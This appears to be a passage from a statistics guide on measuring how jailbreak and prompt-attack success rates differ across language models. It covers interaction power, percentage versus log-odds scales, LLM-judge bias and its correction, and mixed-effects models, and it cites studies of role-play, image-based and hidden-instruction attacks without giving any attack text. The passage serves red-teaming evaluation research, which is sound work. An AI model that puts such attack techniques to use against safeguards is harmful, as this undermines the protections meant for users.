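Some statisticians disagree that interactions are harder to detect. MRC CBU simulated a balanced four-group experiment in *Is it really difficult to detect interactions?* and found that power was about 35% for both main effects and the interaction. The disagreement mostly comes from how people code the predictors in a regression.

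A regression on the four cells contains one number for the attack condition, one for the variant, and their product. The coefficient of the product estimates the interaction. In Gelman's simulation, with 1,000 data points and no true effects, three common codings gave these standard errors:

| Values given to the two levels | Main effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 and 0.5 | 0.63 | 1.26 |
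| 0 and 1 | 0.89 | 1.26 |
| −1 and 1 | 0.31 | 0.31 |

If each factor's levels are coded as −0.5 and 0.5, the coefficients are the main effect and the difference of differences, and the interaction's standard error is twice the main effect's. Coding the levels as −1 and 1 divides the main effect's coefficient and standard error by two, and the interaction's by four. The two standard errors are now equal, but the interaction's P value is the same because the ratio of its estimate to its standard error hasn't changed.

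Walwyn, Kingkaew and colleagues (2026, *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions*) trace the claim of equal precision to R. A. Fisher and Frank Yates, who developed factorial experiments for agriculture in the 1920s and 1930s. Yates defined the interaction as half the difference of differences, partly so that it would have the same standard error as the main effects. On his scale, an interaction equal to a main effect of 10 points means that the template's effect differs by 20 points between the two variants. The template would have to do nothing on one variant and add 20 points on the other, as in the last row of the table for rates near 30%.

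*Do factorial designs really provide equal power for interactions as main effects?* (Jones, 2025) makes a similar point with a simulation of two treatments. When all three coefficients were equal, the power was 83% for each main effect and 82% for the interaction. Making them equal required giving three cells the same average and putting the whole effect in the cell that received both treatments, which Jones calls a contrived case.

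This pattern is less contrived for attacks. A template would produce exactly this pattern if it succeeded on one developer's models and failed on another's, and plain requests succeeded equally often on both. But the power would then be equal because the interaction is large, not because of the coding.

When the variants are coded 0 and 1, the template's coefficient is its effect on the variant coded 0, which can be mistaken for its main effect. The coefficient is 20 points with A1 as the baseline and 10 with B1, but the main effect is 15. The coefficient's standard error is also √2 times that of the main effect, because only the baseline variant's trials contribute. Many regression programs use 0 and 1 by default, and a commenter on Gelman's later explanation of the rule describes a published paper that misread such a coefficient as an average effect.

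Walwyn and colleagues object to the blanket advice that a trial needs four times as many patients to study interactions. They have a point, because the multiplier depends on what the trial compares and how large the interaction is. Statisticians were already debating interactions in 1935, when Jerzy Neyman called those between two factors "practically undetectable" in experiments of the usual size. Yates replied that only a factorial experiment can assess an interaction. Both were right, so a team with too few trials to estimate an interaction precisely should still test every variant under every attack condition and report the estimate with its wide interval.

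### Effects that vanish, shrink or reverse

Follow-up studies often aim to show that an effect found in one setting disappears in another. For example, a team that has found its template raises the success rate on A2 may want to show that the template no longer works on A3, the safety fine-tune of A2. Uri Simonsohn worked out on Data Colada, a blog about research methods, that the second study needs at least twice as many observations per cell to keep the power of the first.

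To derive the rule, suppose the first study had n trials in each of its two cells, so its estimate had variance 2σ²/n. The second has four cells with n′ trials each, and its difference of differences has variance 4σ²/n′. If the fine-tune removes a fraction f of the original effect, the two studies have equal power when

n′/n = 2/f².

If the effect vanishes, f is 1 and each cell needs twice as many trials. There are also twice as many cells, so the total is four times as large. If the effect drops by 70%, each cell needs 2/0.7², or about four, times as many trials, and the total is about eight times as large. For a 10-point effect at success rates near 30%, the first study needs 660 trials. The follow-up needs 2,640 if the effect vanishes on A3, and about 5,400 if 3 of the 10 points remain.

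A team that keeps the old number of trials per cell reduces its power from 80% to 51%, even if the fine-tune removes the effect completely. Simonsohn's example is a 1988 psychology experiment in which people found cartoons funnier while holding a pen between their teeth than between their lips. The first study had 31 people per cell. The second, which tested whether a change in the procedure weakened the effect, needed at least 62 per cell but had 21. The interaction was not significant, and the researchers took this as support for their theory.

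Reversals need fewer trials because f is greater than 1. Simonsohn estimates that a reversal still needs 30% to 50% more observations per cell than the original effect, which corresponds to a reversed effect about a fifth as large as the original. If the effect reverses completely, f is 2 and each cell needs half as many trials as before.

Gelman's default assumption that an interaction is half the size of the main effect is therefore a poor guide when an attack helps against one model and backfires on another. For Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-4.1 in the experiment by Sakib and colleagues, the average change was 9 points and the interaction was 114 points. By the formulas above, detecting an interaction that large takes about a fortieth of the trials needed to detect the average effect. But those two models are among the most extreme of the 13, so most pairs will have smaller interactions.

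Walwyn and colleagues describe a medical trial with more modest numbers, which tested two kinds of text messages meant to help smokers quit. Among the 1,310 people who reported their smoking a month later, 41% of those who got neither kind had stopped, compared with 43% for each kind alone and 31% for both together. Neither main effect was significant, but the interaction was. Reporting only the main effects would have left out that the two kinds of messages seemed to work against each other.

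Montgomery and colleagues consider an interaction twice as large as the main effects very unlikely in practice. But in their own trial of decision aids, the interaction was 12 points and the main effects were 9.4 and 4.2, because patients who had used one aid gained little from the second. Anyone planning a study should estimate the success rate in every cell from what the attack is likely to do on each variant, then calculate the interaction from those rates.

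### Significant on one model, not on another

People often claim an interaction without testing for one. They test the attack's effect on each of two models separately, find it significant on one but not the other, and conclude that the attack affects the two models differently. Simonsohn lists this mistake among the reasons so many small studies seem to find interactions.

Suppose the template raises the success rate from 20% to 30% on C2 and from 20% to 26% on D2, with 200 independent trials per cell. The P value is 2% for C2 and 15% for D2, but the two effects differ by only 4 points, with a standard error of 6.0 points. The interval for the interaction runs from about −8 to 16 points and its P value is about 50%, so these results don't justify reporting that the template works on C2 but not on D2.

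Concluding that two models differ because an effect is significant in one but not the other produces many false claims, even when the true effects are identical. If each model's test has 80% power, the chance that exactly one of the two is significant is 2 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 32%. At 50% power, it is 50%. A proper test of the interaction would have a false-positive rate of 5%.

The opposite mistake is also possible. In the first example, the template's effect is significant on both A1 and B1, but this doesn't mean it is equally large on both. Estimating the difference between the two effects and reporting its interval avoids both mistakes.

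### One difference of differences per prompt

The calculations so far treat all trials as independent. If every variant receives the same base prompts under both conditions, the team can use the pairing to make the interaction more precise. For each prompt it calculates

D = (A1 with template − A1 plain) − (B1 with template − B1 plain),

where each outcome is 0 or 1. The average of D over the prompts is the interaction. The team then runs an ordinary paired test, with D in place of the simple difference between two models.

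Suppose that in the first example D is 1 on 40 prompts, −1 on 20 and 0 on the other 140. The average is 20/200, the same 10 points as before. The variance of D is 60/200 − 0.10² = 0.29, so the standard error is 3.8 points, compared with 5.2 when we treated the trials as independent. The interval was −0.3 to 20.3 points and is now 2.5 to 17.5, and P falls from just under 6% to 0.9%.

As in any paired comparison, part of each prompt's difficulty cancels out. If the template helps a prompt on A1, it is also somewhat more likely to help that prompt on B1, so part of that gain cancels out too. By the usual formula, 228 shared prompts, or about 910 trials, give 80% power for the 10-point interaction. Reaching the same power with independent trials would take about 1,730.

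The permutation test for paired differences also works with D, and the signs for related prompts again have to change together.

Repeated measurements also help in studies with human participants. In MRC CBU's simulation, some participants took part in both levels of one factor but only one level of the other. The estimate of the interaction was as precise as that of the repeated factor's effect, and more precise than that of the other factor's effect. *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* found that such mixed designs raised the power for interactions by 75% with the same number of people.

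With twelve variants, the team subtracts the prompt's average change over all variants from its change on D3 and tests the mean of the result. Pairing also alters the factor of M − 1. If the changes on any two variants have correlation ρ across prompts, the ratio of the variances becomes

(M − 1)(1 − ρ) / (1 + (M − 1)ρ).

For twelve variants and ρ = 0.2, this ratio is 2.75 instead of 11. It is lower mostly because the average effect is estimated less precisely, since a prompt that suits the template on every variant shifts all twelve changes in the same direction. The variance of D3's deviation is only 20% lower than it would be with uncorrelated changes.

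### A study of models, images and languages

Ford, Van Doren and colleagues (2026), in *Same Model, Different Weakness*, report interactions from a crossed attack study. They used 363 prompts, each in text-only and image versions, in both US English and Mexican Spanish. They sent every version to Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Pixtral Large and Qwen Omni. Nine native speakers per language rated how harmful each response was, giving 52,272 ratings of 5,808 responses. Any rating above the lowest of five levels counted as a successful attack.

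The success rate on Pixtral fell from 50.5% in English to 32.0% in Spanish, and on GPT-5 from 18.1% to 11.2%. It hardly changed on Claude (11.3% and 11.4%) and rose on Qwen from 31.2% to 35.6%. Pixtral was therefore the most vulnerable model in English, and Qwen in Spanish. The interaction, measured as the difference between the changes on these two models, is about 23 points, three times the average change of 7 points.

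Ford and colleagues analysed the ratings on the log-odds scale, where effects can look different than in percentage points. Their results are odds ratios, and a value of 1 means no difference. For Pixtral and Claude, the intervals widen step by step as the comparison becomes more specific:

| Comparison | Odds ratio | 95% interval | Width in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixtral against Claude, all data | 11.57 | 10.72 to 12.60 | 0.16 |
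| The same, English only | 21.99 | 19.54 to 24.60 | 0.23 |
| The same, Spanish only | 6.10 | 5.48 to 6.81 | 0.22 |
| Interaction with Spanish, image versions | 0.38 | 0.30 to 0.47 | 0.45 |

The interaction's interval is 2.8 times as wide as the interval for the overall comparison. A factor of 2 arises because the interaction is a difference of differences, and a further factor of √2 because this estimate uses only the image versions, which are half of the data. The corresponding interaction for GPT-5 is 0.53, with an interval from 0.42 to 0.67, which has almost the same width.

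Ford and colleagues coded Claude, English and the image versions as the baseline, so the figures of 0.38 for Pixtral and 0.53 for GPT-5 compare each model's change from English to Spanish with Claude's change. The paper describes them as drops in each model's own vulnerability under Spanish prompting, which is nearly equivalent here because Claude's rate barely changed.

The same coding matters more for one of their main conclusions, that Spanish weakens attacks that rely on wording and strengthens those that rely on images. The interaction of Spanish with role-play is 0.45 (0.36 to 0.56), relative to attacks that add noise to the prompt. For harmful images it is 1.58 (1.33 to 1.87), relative to text embedded in an image. The second figure could also arise if both kinds of image attack became less effective in Spanish and embedded text lost more, so it doesn't by itself show that harmful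 images became more effective.

Role-play also shows how much the design affects precision. Its overall advantage over adding noise has an odds ratio of 2.16, with an interval from 1.02 to 4.04. In log-odds, that interval is three times as wide as the one for role-play's interaction with Spanish. Each prompt used only one technique, so the overall comparison depends on which prompts happened to use role-play. But every prompt appeared in both languages, so the prompt's difficulty largely cancels out of the interaction.

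Ford and colleagues conclude that Spanish amplifies the models' sensitivity to images because the difference between text-only and image versions was distinguishable from zero for all four models in Spanish, but only for Pixtral in English. Yet Pixtral's observed gap shrank from 9.9 points in English to 2.6 in Spanish. The other three models had gaps under 2 points in both languages, and Ford and colleagues would have to estimate the changes in those gaps to support their conclusion.

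All these intervals are probably too narrow for claims about new responses. The statistical model accounts for differences in how often prompts succeed and how strict raters are, but it treats the nine ratings of each response as independent evidence about the language model. If a response happened to be unusually harmful, all nine ratings would reflect that same chance result. In the worst case, where raters always agreed, the standard errors would be about three times as large. Pixtral's interaction would still be distinguishable from no effect, but GPT-5's would not.

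## When does an apparent interaction come from the scale or the judge?

In the study by Ford and colleagues, switching from English to Spanish lowered the attack success rate by 18.5 percentage points on Pixtral and 6.9 on GPT-5. The interaction looks large in percentage points but nearly disappears on a proportional scale, where the success rate fell by 37% on Pixtral and 38% on GPT-5.

Whether two models respond differently to an attack can depend on the scale. It can also depend on the judge, if the judge makes more mistakes on one model's responses than on the other's. More trials reduce the noise in the estimated interaction, but they solve neither problem.

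### Percentage points and log-odds

If the success rate is p, the odds of success are p/(1 − p), so a rate of 20% gives odds of 0.25, or one success for every four failures. Logistic models add effects on the scale of log-odds, which are the logarithm of the odds.

Suppose the template raises the success rate from 2% to 10% on D1, a well-defended variant, and from 40% to 78% on C3, a weak one. The gains are 8 and 38 points, so the interaction is 30 points. The odds rise from 0.020 to 0.111 on D1 and from 0.67 to 3.5 on C3, so the template multiplies them by about 5.4 on both variants. On the log-odds scale, the template adds about 1.7 to each, and the interaction is practically zero.

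The direction of an interaction can even depend on the scale. If a template raises success from 10% to 30% on one model and from 50% to 75% on another, the second model has the larger increase in percentage points (25 against 20), but the first has the larger odds ratio (3.9 against 3.0).

*Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data*, a guide for medical researchers, points out that when two factors both affect an outcome, the effect of one must vary with the other on the difference scale, the ratio scale, or both. For example, adding ten percentage points doubles a rate of 10% but raises a rate of 40% by only a quarter. Attack studies nearly always compare models with different baselines, so an attack that works at all will show an interaction on some scale. A reported interaction therefore means little unless the scale is named.

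### Floors and ceilings

The problem is worst when strong models refuse almost everything and weak ones comply with almost everything. A model that already complies with 95% of plain requests can't gain more than 5 points from any template. The table shows what happens if a template multiplies the odds by 5.44 on every model:

| Plain request | Template | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2.7% | 2.2 |
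| 2% | 10% | 8 |
| 40% | 78% | 38 |
| 95% | 99% | 4 |

*Interactions in Logit Regressions* (Simonsohn, 2017) calls these differences "mechanical" interactions because they come from the curve that turns log-odds into probabilities. It uses "conceptual" only for cases where one factor really changes the influence of the other.

Economists know the point from Ai and Norton (2003), in *Interaction terms in logit and probit models*. They showed that an interaction's effect on the probability can have the opposite sign to its coefficient in the regression. Norton, Wang and Ai, in *Computing interaction effects and standard errors in logit and probit models*, give the formula for two yes-or-no factors. Let L(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) be the function that turns log-odds into a probability. If β₀ is the log-odds for the plain request on the first variant, β₁ the effect of the template, β₂ the difference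 between the variants and β₁₂ the interaction coefficient, the interaction in probabilities is

L(β₀ + β₁ + β₂ + β₁₂) − L(β₀ + β₁) − L(β₀ + β₂) + L(β₀).

The interaction measured in success rates is usually not zero when β₁₂, the interaction coefficient in the logistic model, is zero. For D1 and C3, β₀ is −3.89, β₁ is 1.69 and β₂ is 3.49, which gives an interaction of 30 percentage points even with β₁₂ at zero. Ai and Norton found 72 articles in 13 economics journals that used interaction terms in nonlinear models like this one, and none of them interpreted the coefficient correctly.

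Using log-odds avoids the mechanical interaction, but success rates near zero still provide little information. With 200 independent trials per cell, the 30-point interaction between D1 and C3 has an interval of about 20 to 40 points. The ratio of the two odds ratios is close to 1, but its interval is wide, about 0.3 to 3.3, mostly because D1's plain requests succeeded only 4 times. The data are compatible with no interaction in log-odds and with a threefold difference between the odds ratios. If a cell has no successes, its log-odds are undefined. A common fix is to add half a success and half a failure to each cell, but the result then depends heavily on that adjustment.

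### Interactions that no scale removes

Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, imagined a memory experiment in which people seem to forget faster in one condition than another. The experimenter measures the probability of a correct answer but wants to know the quality of the stored information, and nobody knows the exact curve relating the two. Loftus drew four possible curves for the same data. Two kept the interaction, one removed it and one reversed it.

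He concluded that if we know only that the measured probability rises with the underlying quantity, we can interpret only interactions that cross. Suppose the template raises success on both variants. If the same variant is more vulnerable under both conditions, some rescaling that preserves the order of the four rates will make the two gains equal. If the variants change places, the one that starts lower and ends higher has the larger gain on every order-preserving scale, because its range includes the other's. Rescaling also can't make the changes equal when the template raises success on one variant and lowers it on the other, because no order-preserving scale turns a rise into a fall.

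In the experiment by Sakib and colleagues, Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-4.1 have a crossing interaction because their success rates moved in opposite directions. Pixtral and Qwen also have one because their order reversed between English and Spanish. The difference between Pixtral and GPT-5 is removable, since taking ratios almost eliminates it.

Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, add a category for interactions on the border between removable and non-removable. A1 and B1 both started at 10% and rose to 30% and 20%, so A1's gain is larger on every scale. But if B1's true plain rate is 9%, which 200 trials can't distinguish from 10%, a scale that greatly stretches the gap between 9% and 10% could make the gains equal. Such a scale would be strange, and in log-odds the interaction would remain, with odds ratios of 3.9 for A1 and 2.5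 for B1. An interaction counts as removable if any scale removes it, even one that isn't sensible.

Wagenmakers and colleagues also warn that any curved relationship between the measurement and the underlying quantity can cause this problem, even away from 0% and 100%. They surveyed psychologists, textbooks and a year of one journal, and found that most researchers were still unaware of the problem 33 years after Loftus.

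Main effects can also be uninterpretable. Garcia-Marques, Garcia-Marques and Brauer (2014), in *Buy three but get only two*, argue that the smallest of the three effects in a two-by-two design (two main effects and the interaction) is always uninterpretable. For Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-4.1, the smallest is the main effect of where the attacker hides the instruction, which averages 9 points. Moving the instruction multiplied the success rate by 8.5 on Gemini-3-Flash and divided it by 8.1 on GPT-4.1, so in ratios the average effect almost disappears while the interaction remains very large.

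### Which scale to use

Percentage points suit questions about expected harm. If 1,000 harmful requests reach each variant, the template produces about 80 additional successes on D1 and 380 on C3. Someone deciding which model to fix first needs those numbers, because the equal odds ratios don't show this difference. Epidemiologists follow the same convention. *Annual Research Review*, an article on developmental disorders, reports general agreement that absolute differences are the right scale for public health.

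Log-odds are better for comparing models with different baselines. On the percentage scale, an attack will tend to look most effective on models with middling success rates, regardless of how it affects their refusals. A researcher who wants to know whether safety training changed a model's response to the template, and not just its baseline, should look at log-odds first. Simonsohn similarly recommends the change in probability for applied questions and the coefficient for conceptual ones.

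I would add a caution to his second recommendation, if a report could speak in the first person; log-odds are not a neutral scale.

Suppose an experiment compares five attempts per request with one. For a request with a 2% chance of success per attempt, the odds of at least one success rise by a factor of 5.2. For a request with a 40% chance, they rise by a factor of 17.8. The mechanism is the same in both cases, yet there is a large interaction on the log-odds scale. Ratios are the natural scale when success needs two steps, such as getting past the refusal and then getting a competent answer, because a template that affects only the first step multiplies the success rate by the same factor at any level of competence.

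The team should choose its main scale before seeing the results, because testing both and reporting whichever is significant gives it two chances of a false positive. It should then report the interaction on both scales and the success rate in every cell, so readers can check the interaction on the scale they prefer. The guideline *Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE)* describes a similar layout for medical studies.

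### How judge errors distort an effect

Changing the scale requires no new data. Judge errors are harder to deal with because they are already in the recorded zeros and ones.

A judge's sensitivity, Se, is the probability that it records a success when the attack really succeeded. Its specificity, Sp, is the probability that it records a failure when the attack really failed. If p is the true success rate, the judge correctly records a share Se · p as successes and wrongly adds a share (1 − Sp)(1 − p). The observed rate is therefore

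q = Se · p + (1 − Sp)(1 − p) = (1 − Sp) + J · p, with J = Se + Sp − 1.

J, or Youden's index, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. Subtracting one observed rate from another cancels the constant 1 − Sp, so the observed difference is the true difference multiplied by J.

Suppose the template raises the true success rate from 10% to 30% on each of two variants. The judge's specificity is 0.95 for both, but its sensitivity is 0.9 for the first and 0.7 for the second, perhaps because the second adds disclaimers to its harmful answers.

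| | True rate | Observed, sensitivity 0.9 | Observed, sensitivity 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 10% | 13.5% | 11.5% |
| Template | 30% | 30.5% | 24.5% |
| Effect | 20 points | 17 points | 13 points |

The 4-point interaction comes entirely from the judge.

The judge's error rates can also differ between attack conditions. Suppose the template makes the first variant produce rambling role-play, which raises the judge's false positive rate from 5% to 10%. The observed effect on that variant is then 20.5 points instead of 17, because the false positive rate no longer cancels when one condition is subtracted from the other.

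Even a judge with the same error rates everywhere can create an interaction in log-odds. With a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.95 on both D1 and C3, the observed odds ratios are 2.2 and 3.9, although the true ones are almost equal. False positives cause most of the distortion on D1, where real successes are rare. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about content moderation, where the false positive rate increasingly dominates the relative error as violations become rarer. If the true success rate is 1%, the judge above records a rate of 5.9%, and about 85% of its recorded successes are false.

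### Evidence that judges differ by model

Chouldechova and colleagues count judge error as a failure of measurement validity and show that equal accuracy on two systems doesn't prevent it. In their example, both systems have a true success rate of 50% and the judge is right 80% of the time on each, yet the observed rates are 46% and 60%. This happens if the judge's sensitivity is 0.76 and its false positive rate 0.16 on one system, and 0.90 and 0.30 on the other.

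Andriushchenko and colleagues noticed that their judges often mistook a distinctive safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for harm, but rarely made that mistake on other models. In the same work, a rule-based judge gave success rates of 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge gave 64% and 36%, so at least one judge must be badly wrong about at least one model.

Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, tested how much the measured harmful rate depends on the judge's instructions. Six models each answered the 400 harmful requests in HarmBench, a standard test set, once at temperature zero. Claude Sonnet 4-6 then judged the same responses under 12 differently worded prompts that all used the same definition of harm. The share of DeepSeek V3's responses judged harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, a difference of 24.2 points,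 while GPT-4.1's share varied by only 2.1 points. Rewording a prompt without changing its structure or framing moved DeepSeek's rate by up to 20.1 points.

The gap between DeepSeek and GPT-4.1 was 10 points under one wording and 32 under another. GPT-4.1's low rate explains only part of this difference, because the change in wording multiplied the odds by 3.9 for DeepSeek and 1.7 for GPT-4.1. MiniMax M2 shows a crossing interaction, since its average rate fell when the judge assessed each response as a whole instead of claim by claim, while the averages for the other five models rose. The fall was small, though, from about 3% to less than 1%.

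The models' ranking was fairly stable at the extremes. DeepSeek was always the least safe, but GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4-6 changed order between at least two prompts in 84% of resampled datasets. Copyright requests, a quarter of the test set, swung by 39.6 points, while no other category swung by more than 5.4. A study of weapons or fraud requests might therefore find its judge much less sensitive to wording. Zhang had no human labels, so the results show that the prompts disagree but not which is right.

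Messing measured disagreement between judges on AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry group MLCommons. Three judges rated 141 responses from four models. Differences between the judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the average safety score, and disagreements about particular responses for another 16.7%. Wording alone contributed less than 0.5%, but another 12.4% came from wordings that affected the judges differently. In an experiment with a single judge, like Zhang's, that variance would appear as an effect of wording, so Messing's result doesn't necessarily contradict Zhang's.

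Three judges are too few to estimate such shares precisely. The 43.8% matters less for an interaction than the disagreements about particular responses do. A judge who is equally strict with every model shifts all the rates in the same direction, but the disagreements include any tendency of a judge to be harsher on one model.

### Why more trials don't help

Running more trials reduces sampling error but doesn't change J, so it makes a spurious interaction more likely to be statistically significant. In the example with sensitivities of 0.9 and 0.7, the spurious interaction is 4 points at any sample size. With 200 independent trials per cell, its standard error is 5.5 points, and it would be significant about 11% of the time. With 5,000 trials per cell, the standard error is 1.1 points, and it would be significant about 95% of the time.

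Messing's simulations show the same pattern for single scores. Intervals that ignore variation between judges and prompts contain the true value less often as the number of test items increases. Adding judges reduces errors that differ between them. For AILuminate, Messing projected that three judges and three prompts would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. However, averaging the judges' scores does not remove an error that all three share.

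### Correcting the rates

To correct the bias, the team needs some responses that people have labelled. Solving the formula for the true rate gives the Rogan-Gladen estimator, which epidemiologists have used since 1978 for imperfect medical tests:

p = (q + Sp − 1)/(Se + Sp − 1).

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for language model judges and give its variance. If people label m₁ true successes and m₀ true failures, and the judge rates n other responses, the variance is approximately

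[q(1 − q)/n + (1 − p)² · Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + p² · Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / J².

Only the first term shrinks when the team collects more judged trials. The other two depend on the human labels, and a small J inflates all three.

A judge's Se and Sp can differ from one model to another, so they should be estimated separately for each. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), J for the judge Mistral Large was 0.09 on Gemma 3's answers and 0.38 on Qwen 2.5's, on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test. Sharing one calibration between the two models produced a confident estimate with the wrong sign. The judges were assessing correctness rather than harm, but the same arithmetic applies, so the team needs labels for every variant, under both conditions unless it can show that the template doesn't affect the judge.

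Suppose people label 50 additional responses in each of the four cells of the earlier example. The table compares the possible estimates of the interaction, whose true value is zero:

| Estimate | Standard error | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's rates, uncorrected | 5.5 points | Biased by 4 points |
| 50 human labels per cell, no judge | 11.0 points | Ignores the judged trials |
| Rogan-Gladen, calibrated in each cell | 12.8 points | Few true successes to estimate sensitivity |
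| Rogan-Gladen, calibrated once per variant | 8.4 points | Assumes equal errors in both conditions |
| PPI++ in each cell | 8.2 points | Needs labels from every cell |

PPI++ starts from the human-labelled rate and adjusts it by the difference between the judge's rate on all the other responses and its rate on the labelled ones. The weight on this adjustment depends on how well the judge agrees with people. According to Fiedler, *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) found PPI++ more efficient than Rogan-Gladen for 0/1 outcomes. PPI++ is the better choice here.

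Correcting for judge bias makes the estimate less precise. With 200 trials per cell, the uncorrected estimate has a typical total error of 6.8 points, including its bias, which is lower than the error of any corrected estimate in the table. The team can't rely on this advantage, because it can't know the bias without labels and the advantage disappears in a larger experiment. For two variants, the simplest solution may be to have people label all 800 responses. At two minutes each, this takes about 27 hours, removes judge bias and gives a standard error of 5.5 points. Labeling every response in all 24 cells of the running example would take 160 hours, while labeling 50 per cell would take 40.

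Labels help least where successes are rare. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a study of product recommendations, one dataset had only three labels for estimating specificity, and three of its four corrected rates were negative. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an automated judge that reported no defects in a batch where human reviewers confirmed 23. No formula can recover a true rate from a judged rate of zero, so the team should also have people read a random sample of the responses the judge recorded as refusals.

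### Blinding the judge

Some of the errors are easier to prevent than to correct. The UK AI Security Institute's *LLM judges on trial* notes that automated judges tend to give higher grades to models from their own family and to longer responses. The team can remove model names and self-descriptions from the responses, shuffle the order, and pick a judge from outside the four families. In Zhang's experiment, by contrast, Claude Sonnet 4-6 judged its own responses as well as its competitors'. Showing the judge only the base prompt and the response, without the template, also makes the attack condition less likely to influence the verdict.

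Blinding is never complete, because a judge may recognise a model's style even when names are removed. Removing names also does not correct a judge's preference for length. Human labellers need blinding too, including to the judge's verdict. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* reports that its labelling form displayed that verdict. Seeing the verdict pulls people towards agreeing with it, which makes the judge look more accurate than it is.

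## What does a mixed-effects model with random intercepts estimate?

A paired test makes one comparison at a time, so comparing every pair of the twelve variants takes 66 tests. A mixed-effects model analyses all 4,800 trials of the running example together. It estimates the template's effect on each variant and how much success varies between prompts. It can also estimate the variation between variants and between families, which helps when some variants have few trials.

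### The model with fixed variants

Let p be the probability that prompt i succeeds on variant v, and let x be −½ for the plain request and ½ for the template. The logistic model is

log[p/(1 − p)] = μ + βx + γ_v + δ_v·x + u_i, with u_i ~ Normal(0, σ_u²).

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| μ | Overall level, for a prompt of average difficulty |
| β | The template's main effect |
| γ_v | How far variant v lies above or below the overall level |
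| δ_v | How much the template's effect on variant v differs from β (the interaction) |
| u_i | Random intercept: how much easier or harder prompt i is than average |

The twelve γ terms sum to zero, and so do the twelve δ terms, so each set has eleven free coefficients. Together with μ and β, that makes 24 coefficients for 24 cells. Without u_i, the model would reproduce the 24 observed success rates and treat all 4,800 trials as independent.

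The random intercept removes that independence assumption. A prompt with a high u_i is more likely to succeed in each of the 24 cells, so its 24 outcomes are correlated, and the model assumes that trials are independent only after accounting for prompt difficulty. It estimates one number for the prompts, σ_u, rather than 200 separate coefficients, and assumes that prompt difficulty follows a normal distribution with that standard deviation. The model is called "mixed" because it combines fixed coefficients with random ones.

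A model with one random intercept per prompt, u_i, assumes that each prompt shifts the log-odds of attack success by the same amount for every variant and in both conditions. If the team collects ten responses per prompt in each cell (one variant in one condition), those ten will resemble each other more than u_i can explain, so the model needs another random intercept for each combination of prompt and cell.

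### Random intercepts for families and variants

The γ terms treat the twelve variants as unrelated. To use the family structure, the team replaces them with two random intercepts:

log[p/(1 − p)] = μ + βx + F_f + V_v + u_i,

where F_f is the shift shared by all variants in family f and V_v is the additional shift of a single variant. Each has its own normal distribution, with standard deviations σ_F and σ_V. Two trials on A1 and A2 are now correlated even if they use different prompts, because both contain F_A. As written, the template has the same log-odds effect on every variant, and letting that effect vary takes random slopes.

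Variants are nested in families, because A2 belongs only to family A. Prompts are crossed with variants, because every variant receives every prompt. The model specification must reflect this difference. If the data table labels the variants 1, 2 and 3 within each family and the team enters "variant" as a crossed factor, the program will fit one shared effect for A1, B1, C1 and D1, as if they had something in common. Unique labels such as A1 and B1 prevent this.

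### Partial pooling

Suppose the team loses access to D3 after 20 template trials, of which 12 succeeded. The team could estimate D3's success rate as 60%, using only its own trials, or as the family's average, say 30%, on the grounds that 20 trials are too few to trust. A random intercept gives an estimate between the two, an approach called partial pooling.

Leaving the prompt intercepts aside, the estimate in log-odds is roughly

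w · (D3's own log-odds) + (1 − w) · (family average), with w = σ_V²/(σ_V² + s²),

where s² is the sampling variance of D3's log-odds, or 1/12 + 1/8 = 0.208 for 12 successes and 8 failures. *Hierarchical Bayesian Models*, a chapter of an online textbook, describes this as weighting each source of information by its relative precision. If variants within a family have a standard deviation of 0.5, w is 0.25/(0.25 + 0.208), or 55%:

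| D3's results | Own rate | Weight on own rate | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 of 20 | 60% | 55% | 46% |
| 120 of 200 | 60% | 92% | 58% |

The model estimates σ_V from the data, so the team doesn't choose the amount of pooling. If the variants in each family are nearly identical, σ_V is small and D3's estimate moves most of the way to 30%. If they differ widely, it stays near 60%.

On average over many variants, the pooled estimates are closer to the truth than the separate ones, but they can be worse for a variant whose true rate is unusual. If a fine-tune has broken D3's safety training, its true rate may be 60%, and pooling makes it look safer than it is. A team searching for its most dangerous variant should therefore report the unpooled rate and its interval next to the pooled one.

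### Fixed or random?

Variants should be fixed effects when the question is about these particular models. A developer deciding whether to release A3, for example, wants to know about A3 and would test the same models again if it repeated the experiment. Variants should be random effects when they represent a wider population, as in a claim that a template works on models of this kind. Likewise, random prompt intercepts suit a claim about harmful requests in general, while fixed ones suit a claim about these 200 prompts.

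Random intercepts also require exchangeability, which means that shuffling the labels would lose no information. The chapter *Bayesian hierarchical models* gives an example from experiments with people, where test items are numbered arbitrarily but trial numbers carry information because people get practised or tired over time.

The variants in the running example are not exchangeable if A3 is a safety fine-tune of A2, or if the numbers 1 to 3 run from the smallest model to the largest. Adding fixed terms for size and safety fine-tuning solves this problem. The random intercept then covers only the differences that these terms don't explain, and the labels may well be unrelated to those differences.

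Partial pooling is a reason to use random intercepts for language models even when the study is about those particular models, but statisticians disagree about whether it is a sufficient reason. Four families are also too few to estimate σ_F well. In the running example, it is safer to treat variants as fixed and prompts as random.

### Reading the output of a published model

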